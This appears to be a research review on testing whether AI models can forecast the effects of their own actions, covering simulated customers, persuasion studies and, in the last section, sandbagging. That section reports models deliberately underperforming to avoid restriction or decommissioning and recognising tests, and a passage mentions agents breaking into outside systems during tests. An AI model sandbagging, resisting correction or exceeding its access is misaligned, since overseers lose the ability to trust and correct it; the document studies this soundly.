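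## Can simulated worlds and simulated people settle these forecasts?

In the desk sale, the agent gave three forecasts, but only one could be checked because the agent could open at only one of $200, $240 and $280 with the same buyer. If the buyer is a computer program, the evaluator can copy it and try all three prices. A simulation can settle every forecast the agent makes, quickly and without upsetting anyone. But this only shows how the program responds, and programs that imitate people have so far differed from people enough to change a test's results.

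### Copying the world

The method has five steps:

1. Run the simulation up to the moment of decision and save it.
2. Show the agent a report on the situation, ask for a forecast for each action, and lock the answers.
3. Make one copy of the saved file for each action.
4. Carry out a different action in each copy. If doing nothing is an option, leave one copy alone.
5. Run every copy to the deadline, and score each forecast against what happened in its own copy.

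When the buyer is a language model, the saved file contains only the conversation so far and the buyer's private instructions, such as a limit of $230. Suppose only the $200 and $240 copies end in a deal. The agent's forecasts of 75%, 60% and 30% then score 0.06, 0.16 and 0.09, and all three count.

The copies share the same past, so the buyer is equally keen in each and keenness can't confound the results. Because the evaluator tries every action, the agent gains nothing by lying about any one of them. But it can still make low forecasts come true by refusing every offer.

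The evaluator can include actions that nobody should try on an unsuspecting person, such as inventing a rival buyer. Comparing a model's forecasts for honest and dishonest openings would show whether it is particularly skilled at manipulation or just knows how buyers behave.

### ForecastBench-Sim

Lee and colleagues use this method in Freeciv. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's treasury, cities and technologies. It then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The benchmark's design covers passive forecasts, observational conditionals and forecasts of interventions, but the first release omits observational conditionals because they require a large collection of games.

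To test interventions, the researchers piloted two edits to saved games. One switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models answered the same questions with and without being told about the edit, and the researchers measured how much closer the informed answers were to the outcome in the edited game. All nine models improved on average when told about the edit, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

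A gain of this kind doesn't show that a model knows the size of the effect. If b is the forecast without the edit, c is the forecast with it, and p is the true probability in the edited game, the expected improvement in the Brier score is

(b − p)² − (c − p)²

Suppose an edit raises the true probability from 50% to 55%, and a model raises its forecast from 40% to 65%. This change improves the model's score by 0.0125, even though it is five times as large as the edit's true effect.

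Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo check on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine models. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The researchers conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But it seems to have responded badly, unlike the nine models. The researchers describe the pilots as demonstrations, too small to be a full benchmark of interventions. The larger *CivWorldBench* later found that most models overstate effects.

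The passive questions were hard too. The nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, so at long range they did worse than always saying 50%. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so misreading the reports doesn't explain their errors. They also underestimated disasters. In the longest forecasts, about half of the treasuries fell below a level that the models had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. A planner with the same weakness would be too confident that its plans were safe.

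The researchers warn that skill at forecasting Freeciv's simple, rule-following civilisations may not carry over to opponents who adapt. There is also no useful human score yet. Ten people answered 24 questions in a pilot, and their averaged forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

### Running each copy many times

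A single run of each copy can mislead, because chance events such as the results of battles differ between runs. Lee and colleagues propose running the same starting position many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. The evaluator would then compare the forecast with the share of runs in which the event happened. They haven't yet done this. For a forecast f, a true probability p and a share s from N runs, the expected score is

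E[(f − s)²] = (f − p)² + p(1 − p) / N

The second term comes from chance and shrinks as N grows. If a simulated apology raises the chance of settlement from 50% to 55%, the figures are:

| Runs for each action | Part of the score due to chance, with an apology | Standard error of the measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 71 points |
| 10 | 0.025 | 22 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 2 points |
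| 5,000 | 0.00005 | 1 point |

With one run of each copy, the measured effect can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. With 5,000 runs, it is precise enough to show whether a forecast of 5 points or one of 10 is closer. However, the extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the effect in the simulator. If the simulated opponents forgive more easily than people do, adding runs won't correct the resulting error.

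### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how far simulated customers differ from real people. They used 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays the customer. 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers. The tasks, the agent (GPT-5.2) and the automatic marking were the same whoever played the customer.

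The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

Simulated customers made the job easier by being polite and well organised. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A person playing the customer gave a name and postcode in fragments, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave all the details in full sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

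This gap is large enough to make a forecast useless. An agent that always gives itself a 77.8% chance of success would have an expected Brier score of 0.173 with the easiest simulator but 0.252 with people, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%.

The result also depends on who or what decides whether the agent succeeded. τ-bench's program compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Of the conversations the program marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successes, and of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. The program and a person could therefore disagree about whether a forecast such as "I will solve this customer's problem" came true.

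*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent's forecast of its success rate could therefore be off by about 9 points simply because the evaluator picked a different simulator.

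They then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate over five runs with simulated customers ranged from 0% to 100%, and had people play the customers instead. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Averaged over all levels of difficulty, the success rates were much closer, at 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with people.

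Some of the gap on the hardest tasks could be luck. If the agent can do a task 20% of the time, it will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task will then look impossible. But the agent also succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated customer could have matched both rates.

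Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it more similar to one. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its overall similarity to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues found that a narrower instruction to be less polite reduced the gap for some groups.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

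A simulator that is too easy might still be good enough for comparing actions, because an error that is the same for every action cancels out. Conversely, a simulator can be close to people on each action and still get the difference wrong. In this invented example, two simulators imitate the other side in a dispute:

| | Settled without apology | Settled with apology | Effect of apology |
|---|---|---|---|
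| People | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| First simulator | 65% | 70% | +5 points |
| Second simulator | 52% | 51% | −1 point |

The second simulator looks much more realistic, but a negotiator who relied on it wouldn't apologise.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found the same problem in real data. The data came from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small language models were given each participant's profile and any message they had seen. The models then predicted the participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and effort on a task that paid for tree planting.

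On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average. Simple regressions fitted to human data did about as well, with errors of 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

Li and Ji compared how well several prompts reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that matched those answers best gave the model examples from similar participants, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of effort on the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

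One reason may be that the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. Among the participants, belief in climate change and effort on the task had a correlation of only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. This mistake is worrying because an agent trying to influence an official needs to know what the official will do. The models were small, and the subject was always climate change. Newer models may do better.

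### What a matching effect establishes

Checking that a simulator reproduces an effect already measured in people can tell researchers very little about whether the simulator is accurate. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that if the human effect is close to zero, a simulator that ignores the action altogether will match it.

Suppose a simulator passes if its effect is within a margin m of the human one, allowing for sampling error. If the human effect is h, with a standard error of SE, then a prediction of "no effect" passes whenever

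|h| + 1.645 × SE < m

In one experiment, researchers told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. This changed people's intentions to speak up about the subject by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The left side of the inequality is 0.053, which is below the margin of 0.10, so "no effect" passes. Shao and colleagues' simulation with Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed. But checking only intentions would have missed the simulation's error on beliefs about others' views, which the message changed by 0.351 standard deviations in the experiment and only 0.065 in the simulation.

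The same problem affects collections of experiments. GPT-4 matched 58 effects in an archive of survey experiments, but predicting "no effect" every time would also have matched 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 knew something about the interventions, because a model that ignored the interventions would have matched only about 1.6 such effects by luck.

To validate a simulated buyer, an evaluator should therefore test it with actions known to change what people do. The simulated buyer should reproduce both the direction and the size of the change in the outcome being forecast. Even then, matching how people respond to an opening price is weak evidence that the simulated buyer responds correctly to a threat.

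A model may also match a published experiment because it read about the experiment in training, even if it couldn't predict the result of a new one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this leakage in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one of which checked the models' predictions on new scenarios. In an own-action test, leakage could help both the simulated buyer and the agent that forecasts the buyer's behaviour.

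### When both sides are language models

A model may also forecast a simulated counterparty well because both are language models. They have learned how a buyer is supposed to react from much the same text, and they may make the same mistakes. If one model plays both parts, it only has to predict what it would say itself. Binder and colleagues found that models have an advantage in predicting their own answers, but only for simple features of those answers.

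Neither study of simulated customers measured how much this helps a forecaster. The closest evidence is from Seshadri and colleagues, who found that the agent's success rate varied least from run to run when GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. They suggest that similar models may give steadier results, but they ran each pairing only three times, so the difference could easily be luck.

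An evaluator could measure the advantage by cross-prediction, with two unrelated models each forecasting buyers played by both. These Brier scores are invented:

| Forecaster | Buyer played by model A | Buyer played by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Model B | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The models score 0.195 on average when they forecast themselves and 0.225 when they forecast each other. Each forecaster and each buyer appears once in both averages, so the 0.03 difference can't come just from a better forecaster or an easier buyer.

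This check can't detect mistakes that all language models share. Most of the general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study made the agent's task too easy, so replacing one with another would often have left the same error. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The evaluator should report whether the models still rank in the same order.

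A small human sample can show that a simulator is too easy, but not that it gets small effects right. With unlimited simulated runs, about 90 conversations with people would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. Detecting a 5-point error in the effect of an apology would take about 1,560 people for each option.

Hullman and colleagues recommend using the human sample to correct the simulation, which they call statistical calibration. In the simplest version, the estimate for each action is

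(average for all simulated buyers) + (average for people − average for their simulated counterparts)

Here each person plays a buyer with the same instructions as one of the simulated buyers. Suppose 85% of all simulated buyers agree after an opening price of $200. People play only some of these buyers, and 70% of the people agree, compared with 84% of the simulated buyers with matching instructions. The corrected figure is 85 + (70 − 84) = 71%. If the same calculation gives 53% for $240, the lower price raises the agreement rate by 18 points. The evaluator can then score the agent's forecasts against 71% and 53%.

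The correction saves money only if the simulator accurately predicts which people will agree. If simulated and human answers vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, each person in the corrected study provides as much precision as 2.5 people in an ordinary one. If the correlation is below 0.5, this simple version of the correction is less precise than using the human answers alone.

### Trials with real people

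The most direct way to settle a forecast about people is to let the agent act on them, which works well for harmless actions like choosing an opening price. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study gave informed consent, could leave at any time, and faced nothing worse than a frustrating conversation about a return.

Realistic tests of blackmail or fraud are much harder to run with consent, because volunteers must be told that the threat is fake and then have little reason to give in. Researchers can ask volunteers to play an official under threat, but people may behave differently when nothing is at stake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem even in their own study, where participants played customers who wanted a refund.

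Real trials are also slow. If a dispute takes 90 days to settle, a developer that wants to release a model next month can't wait for the result. And if the evaluator chooses actions at random, some people will receive the threat only to produce data for the test. An agent with access to real people and systems may also do things that nobody approved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

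Real trials are therefore easiest for the forecasts that shops and other ordinary users need, while the most dangerous forecasts have to be checked against simulations. An evaluator who measures a simulator's errors on harmless actions can't safely assume that its errors on harmful ones are similar, because Li and Ji found that a simulator's errors vary with the type of message and are larger for people's behavior than for their beliefs.

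## How well can models forecast the effect of their own messages on people?

Messages are the easiest actions to use when testing how well a model forecasts the effects of its own actions. Because a message is only text, an evaluator can record exactly what the agent did, send the same words to many people, and randomly assign who receives which version. To measure the outcome, the evaluator can ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading. A trial takes minutes, whereas the negotiator's disputes can take 90 days.

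Such a test could measure three different abilities. Suppose an agent wants a councillor to support a new tram line, and she rates her support at 40 out of 100. If the agent's message raises her rating to 52, the agent has persuaded her. If it can tell that this message would move her more than another one, it can compare how persuasive messages are. If it can say in advance that her rating would be about 52 after this message or 43 after the other, it can forecast the effects of its own actions.

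An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A fundraiser with one excellent speech may persuade many people without knowing which of them will give. An agent that expects ratings of 90 and 80 picks the right message for the councillor but greatly overestimates both effects.

### Persuading people

AI systems are now very persuasive in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a policy statement, chatted with a human or an AI persuader, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political subject. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control conversation did:

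| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

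Older research found no such gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models' average advantage over people was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In several studies, a model wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation. Results also varied a lot between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model or setting.

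The AI's advantage in the newer experiments seems to come from how much it says. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI also beat human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined, which covered different ages and political views.

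An agent that gives everyone many facts doesn't need to predict how a particular person will react, so it could do badly on a forecasting test and still be very persuasive.

Persuasion can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, and professional canvassers by 7p. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz that paid participants for correct answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, participants chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. For wrong answers, the figures were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for the humans.

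Most of the effect on beliefs fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A forecast of belief change therefore has to specify when the person will rate the belief again.

### Judging which message persuades

Most of the evidence on judging comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

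Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, showed three open models two replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. The models picked the right one between 57% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then asked the same models to rate each reply on eight features, such as how interesting or truthful it seemed. A statistical classifier trained on these ratings was right between 73% and 83% of the time.

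Gemma 2 was the worst of the three at choosing directly, but the best classifier used its ratings. A model's direct answers can therefore understate how much useful information it can provide, as GPT-4.1's overconfident forecasts of its own coding did. Extracting that information, though, required thousands of pairs with known results.

The task is also hard for newer models. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models one reply at a time and asked whether it had changed the poster's mind. Half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, and the models' accuracy ranged from 54% to 59%, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. Some of the errors may come from how the data was labeled, because a reply counts as a failure even if its author persuaded the poster later in the discussion.

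The answers depended heavily on the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the part of the poster, it said that about 80% of the replies had persuaded it. When it judged the same replies as an outside observer, it said that about 20% had persuaded the poster. It was right about 54% of the time as the poster and 53% as the observer. As observers, all eight models predicted less persuasion than they did as posters, and all underestimated how often people had changed their minds.

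The models also made similar mistakes, agreeing with one another considerably more than with the posters. People were more likely to change their minds after a reply that brought in new material, but the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

### Forecasting how far a person will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of forecasting belief change. Each of 1,035 participants chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated the statement again.

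The researchers secretly instructed GPT-4o to steer about two-thirds of the participants, some towards something harmful, such as depending on AI for company, and others towards something beneficial. It was neutral with the rest. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o used the person's profile.

Afterwards, four models read the conversation and the person's first rating, and forecast the second rating. The table compares the changes they forecast with the actual changes:

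| Forecaster | Correlation | Average size of error | Average forecast minus actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

Llama and Gemini overestimated how much ratings would rise, and GPT-4o underestimated it. These biases are small compared with the errors in their forecasts for individual people.

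The forecasts were less useful than the correlations suggest. Ratings moved up or down by 15.7 points on average, so forecasting no change for everybody would have given an average error of 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o clearly did better. The models look slightly better on root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight. They scored between 20.0 and 21.9 points, compared with about 22 for always forecasting the average change.

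Some of the correlation may also be unrelated to the conversation. A person who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, and a person who happened to set the slider unusually high the first time will probably set it lower the second time. A forecaster who sees the first rating can use both facts without understanding what GPT-4o's messages did. A test of strategic skill would also have to score forecasts of the messages' effect, which is the difference between the average second rating after those messages and the average after neutral ones.

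The forecasters also read the whole conversation before making their forecasts, including the person's replies, which an agent planning a message wouldn't have. If someone writes "I hadn't thought of that", a forecaster has already seen part of the result. These forecasts therefore don't show how well a model could predict the effect of its messages before sending any.

GPT-4o wrote all the messages in the main study and was also the best forecaster. It may have had an advantage in forecasting the effects of its own style of persuasion, or it may just have been better at the task than the other three models. Having the models forecast the effects of another model's messages could separate these explanations. Shen and colleagues repeated the conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the persuader and 115 new participants, whose beliefs moved by almost the same amount. If GPT-4o was also the best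 forecaster for those conversations, an advantage with its own messages couldn't explain that result.

The forecasts were most accurate when GPT-4o had used the person's profile to pursue a harmful aim, and its own forecasts then had a correlation of 0.54. They were least accurate when it had used the profile for a beneficial aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34 across the four models. Shen and colleagues suggest that cruder persuasion is easier to predict. A link between harmful aims and accurate forecasts would be worrying, but the evidence for one is weak. The six groups had roughly 170 people each, and for three of the four models the size of the errors didn't differ reliably between groups.

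Two other results suggest that the models were poor at predicting what moves a given person. Adding age, personality scores, moral values and other details to the prompt made no consistent difference to the forecasts. Existing tools that detect manipulative language predicted even less well, which suggests that recognising a manipulative tactic is a different skill from predicting whether it will work. The best tool's scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with how far people moved, and most of the other correlations were close to zero.

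### Changes during a conversation

A single rating at the end also doesn't show how people reached it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a statement after every message. GPT-5 usually sent four messages, on topics such as whether social media are making people stupid.

The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average change was 23 points, so a forecast of 23 would miss by about 20 points for a typical member of either group. To forecast well, an agent would have to know which group a person belongs to. However, the sorting method would produce two groups even if people varied smoothly,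 and the researchers note that the total amount of movement largely determined the split.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated reader that could forecast such changes. It records as numbers how strongly a person believes the statement and several related claims, such as that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model breaks each message into arguments, and a formula adjusts the beliefs that each argument affects. The language model then writes a reply.

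Moore and colleagues tested the simulated reader on one statement, using data from 76 people. They started it from a participant's initial beliefs and compared the result with what happened to people with similar initial beliefs. Its average error across the statement and the related claims was 14.3 points, compared with 14.5 for both of the ordinary language models playing the reader and 15.1 for another person's answers. They call this a pilot because the gaps are so small.

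Another person's answers are also an easy benchmark to beat. If responses are normally distributed, two random people differ from each other about 1.4 times as much as one person differs from the average. A forecaster who knew only the average response should therefore have a clear advantage over one who copied a single person's answers.

The simulated reader doesn't need the person's real replies, so an agent could run it before sending a message. However, the researchers tested it only after the messages had been sent. GPT-5 wrote the messages but didn't make the forecasts, and the only outcomes tested were beliefs.

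### Forecasts of changed minds in online debates

A forecaster can also estimate the probability that a person will change their mind at all. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) cut off r/ChangeMyView discussions at a random point and asked two Llama models how likely the poster was to eventually award a delta, which marks a changed view. The smaller model had a Brier score of 0.282 and the larger one 0.312, both worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

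After the researchers corrected the forecasts with a small amount of data, the scores improved to 0.236 and 0.238 (lower is better). Even then, the forecasts were no better than always giving the overall frequency of deltas, which mark when posters change their minds. That would have scored about 0.231. The models were old, and a current one might do better.

The models made these forecasts before the outcome, which was whether a discussion between people would end in a publicly acknowledged change of belief. The forecasts were passive because they were about how the discussion would end, not about the effect of any particular message.

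The predictions improved when Freeborn and colleagues added labels for the tactics in each reply. Replies were more likely to earn a delta if they conceded a point or showed empathy, and less likely if they attacked the poster's assumptions. Replies that used logic and evidence were also less likely to earn one, though the effect was smaller.

An agent shouldn't conclude from this that conceding a point will change someone's mind, because these are conditional rates from observational data, like the settlement rates in the apology files. People may concede more when the poster is already being reasonable, and such posters may award more deltas whatever the reply says. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI experimentally, and their result even seems to point the other way on the effect of evidence. With shorter, slower replies and a third as many factual claims, the AI moved people by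 4.2 points less. The two settings differ in many ways, but only the experiment measured the effect of changing the messages.

### A test with forecasts before sending

None of the studies described here has a model write a message, forecast its effect before sending it, and then check the forecast against what people do. A test that met all three conditions could use the charity donations from Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment:

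1. A participant rates how much good a charity does and answers a few questions about themselves.
2. The agent writes two appeals for that person. For each appeal, and for a neutral text about something else, it forecasts the person's next rating and how much of a £1 bonus they will give.
3. The evaluator locks the forecasts and draws lots to choose one of the three texts.
4. The participant reads the text, gives a second rating and decides what to donate.
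5. A different model, which didn't write the appeals, forecasts the results of the same three texts.

The neutral text shows what people would have done anyway. The agent sends one message instead of having a conversation, so it can't change its behaviour afterwards to make its forecast come true.

The evaluator can then check whether the agent's forecasts identify the better of its two appeals. For each person, the evaluator notes whether the appeal they received was the one with the higher forecast. If the people who received the higher-forecast appeal gave no more than the others, the forecasts were useless for choosing between the two, even if their average error was low.

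This comparison would be fairly cheap. If changes in belief ratings have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in Shen and colleagues' study, about 843 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. At five minutes per person and $12 an hour, paying both groups would cost about $1,700. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many people. The evaluator would need a separate calculation for donations, because their standard deviation would be different.

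As with the desk sales, a high score on harmless appeals wouldn't show that the model can predict responses to threats. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme situations, and even their harmful conversations were about subjects like investing and privacy.

### Trying out many messages in advance

A model that forecasts well could write 100 messages, forecast the effect of each one on the reader and send the best, which is the search program from earlier applied to text. How much it gains depends on how much the messages really differ and how well the forecasts track those differences. If both the forecasts and the true effects follow a normal distribution, the expected gain over a randomly chosen message is

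gain = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects on that reader, and r is the correlation between the forecast and true effects of different messages. For 100 messages, m is about 2.5. This gives the following gains in points:

| Spread of true effects (s) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 1 (perfect forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 points | 1.25 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

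Using the 0.46 from Shen and colleagues' study as r would be a mistake, because it comes from comparing different people discussing different subjects, whereas an agent choosing a message has to compare different texts for the same person. A model could be good at the first comparison and useless at the second, as Ning and colleagues found with web searches.

The spread in effect between drafts may also be small. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the average effects of individual persuaders within a group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If an agent's drafts differ this little, even perfect forecasts would add less than 2 points. The spread could be larger for a particular reader, for example if one draft mentions that the tram would stop outside her house.

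An agent without data on the reader might use another model to simulate the reader, and its search could then find messages that work only on that model. Moore and colleagues tested this danger with a persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. Two ordinary language models simulating the reader were swayed more by these repetitions than by GPT-5's arguments. Among six persuaders, this one ranked first with one of the models and second with the other, but last with the simulated reader that tracks beliefs. An agent that relied on the wrong simulated reader could therefore replace a good argument with a bare assertion.

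A search that finds the message with the largest effect on beliefs may not find the one that changes behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on their actions, and conversations full of information did less to produce political action. An agent trying to obtain a donation or a leaked document would have to forecast that outcome directly.

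People with a large audience can avoid most of these problems by experimenting. A campaign could send ten messages to 1,000 people each and keep the one that works best, without forecasting anything. With a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error of each message's average effect would be about 0.7 points. Someone who wants to influence one particular minister can't do this and would depend on forecasts for a single person, which miss by 14 points or more on average even after the forecaster has read the whole conversation.

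## Could a model hide its foresight in such a test?

Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's real ability in an evaluation. Language models can do it when told to, and in at least one experiment a model did it after learning that a high score would have bad consequences. A test of how well a model forecasts the consequences of its own actions is especially vulnerable to sandbagging, because the model would use that same ability to work out what its score will lead to.

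A model that is good at forecasting the effects of its actions can use that skill to predict what its developer will do with its test score, which skill at algebra wouldn't let it do. It may conclude that its developer will restrict or retrain it if it does well. If it also recognises the test and prefers the consequences of a low score, it may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Above some level of ability, scores could therefore fall as foresight improves.

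A model could spoil its score by misreporting its forecast or by acting to make the forecast wrong. Suppose the agent selling a desk correctly believes that it has a 75% chance of a deal if it opens at $200. If it reports 75% and bargains normally, its expected Brier score is 0.19 (lower is better). If it reports 25% instead, the expected score is 0.44. If it reports 75% and then makes sure that the sale falls through, the score is 0.56. On a mathematics test, a model can only misreport its answer, because nothing it does afterward can make a correct answer wrong.

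### Underperformance on instruction

The starting point for this research is *AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). They told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. Its general performance held up, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes, so a check of its overall ability wouldn't have revealed the underperformance. The experiment shows that models can underperform selectively when told to, but not that they would do so unasked.

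In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) used a prompt to give Kimi K2.6 a hidden goal and told it to conceal that goal from its developers. The model then answered ordinary data-analysis questions and never underperformed on purpose. A second version added a note saying that researchers used the questions to test for dangerous capabilities and would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. With the note, Kimi deliberately underperformed on 43% of the questions.

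Whether Kimi held back depended on whether it believed the note. Its written reasoning expressed doubt about the note in 50% of attempts, and it held back in only 6% of those. It accepted the note in 42% of attempts, and held back in about 95% of those. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that made the note more credible, after which it held back on more of the questions, 96% in all. The model acted on a forecast of what its score would cause, although the researchers had supplied both the hidden goal and the consequence.

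### Underperformance without instruction

*Lessons from a Chimp* describes another study, in which the researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers hadn't told it to fail, but they had given it a goal and a reason to think that failing would serve that goal.

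There is less evidence that models hide things without such help. Haroen and colleagues put 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in simple tests where misbehaving would let them avoid a threat such as being decommissioned. A model hiding its aims should have behaved well and given the risk of being caught as its reason. None of the models did this. Most either behaved well out of honesty or misbehaved even though they knew they were in a test. This is mildly reassuring, but the tests gave models a chance to misbehave rather than to underperform, and didn't include the leading closed models.

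A model may also score below its ability without having any motive to do so. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could leave a model that performs poorly in tests but still has the knowledge. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly. An evaluator would see the same low score in each case.

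### How often models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to say whether conversations came from evaluations or from ordinary use, drawing on 413 evaluation records and 333 ordinary ones. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, so models released since may do better still.

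A model with an AUROC of 0.89 can still make many mistakes. It might, for example, flag 75% of tests and 15% of ordinary conversations as tests. If it held back whenever it suspected a test, it would also give worse answers in those ordinary conversations, and its developer would probably notice.

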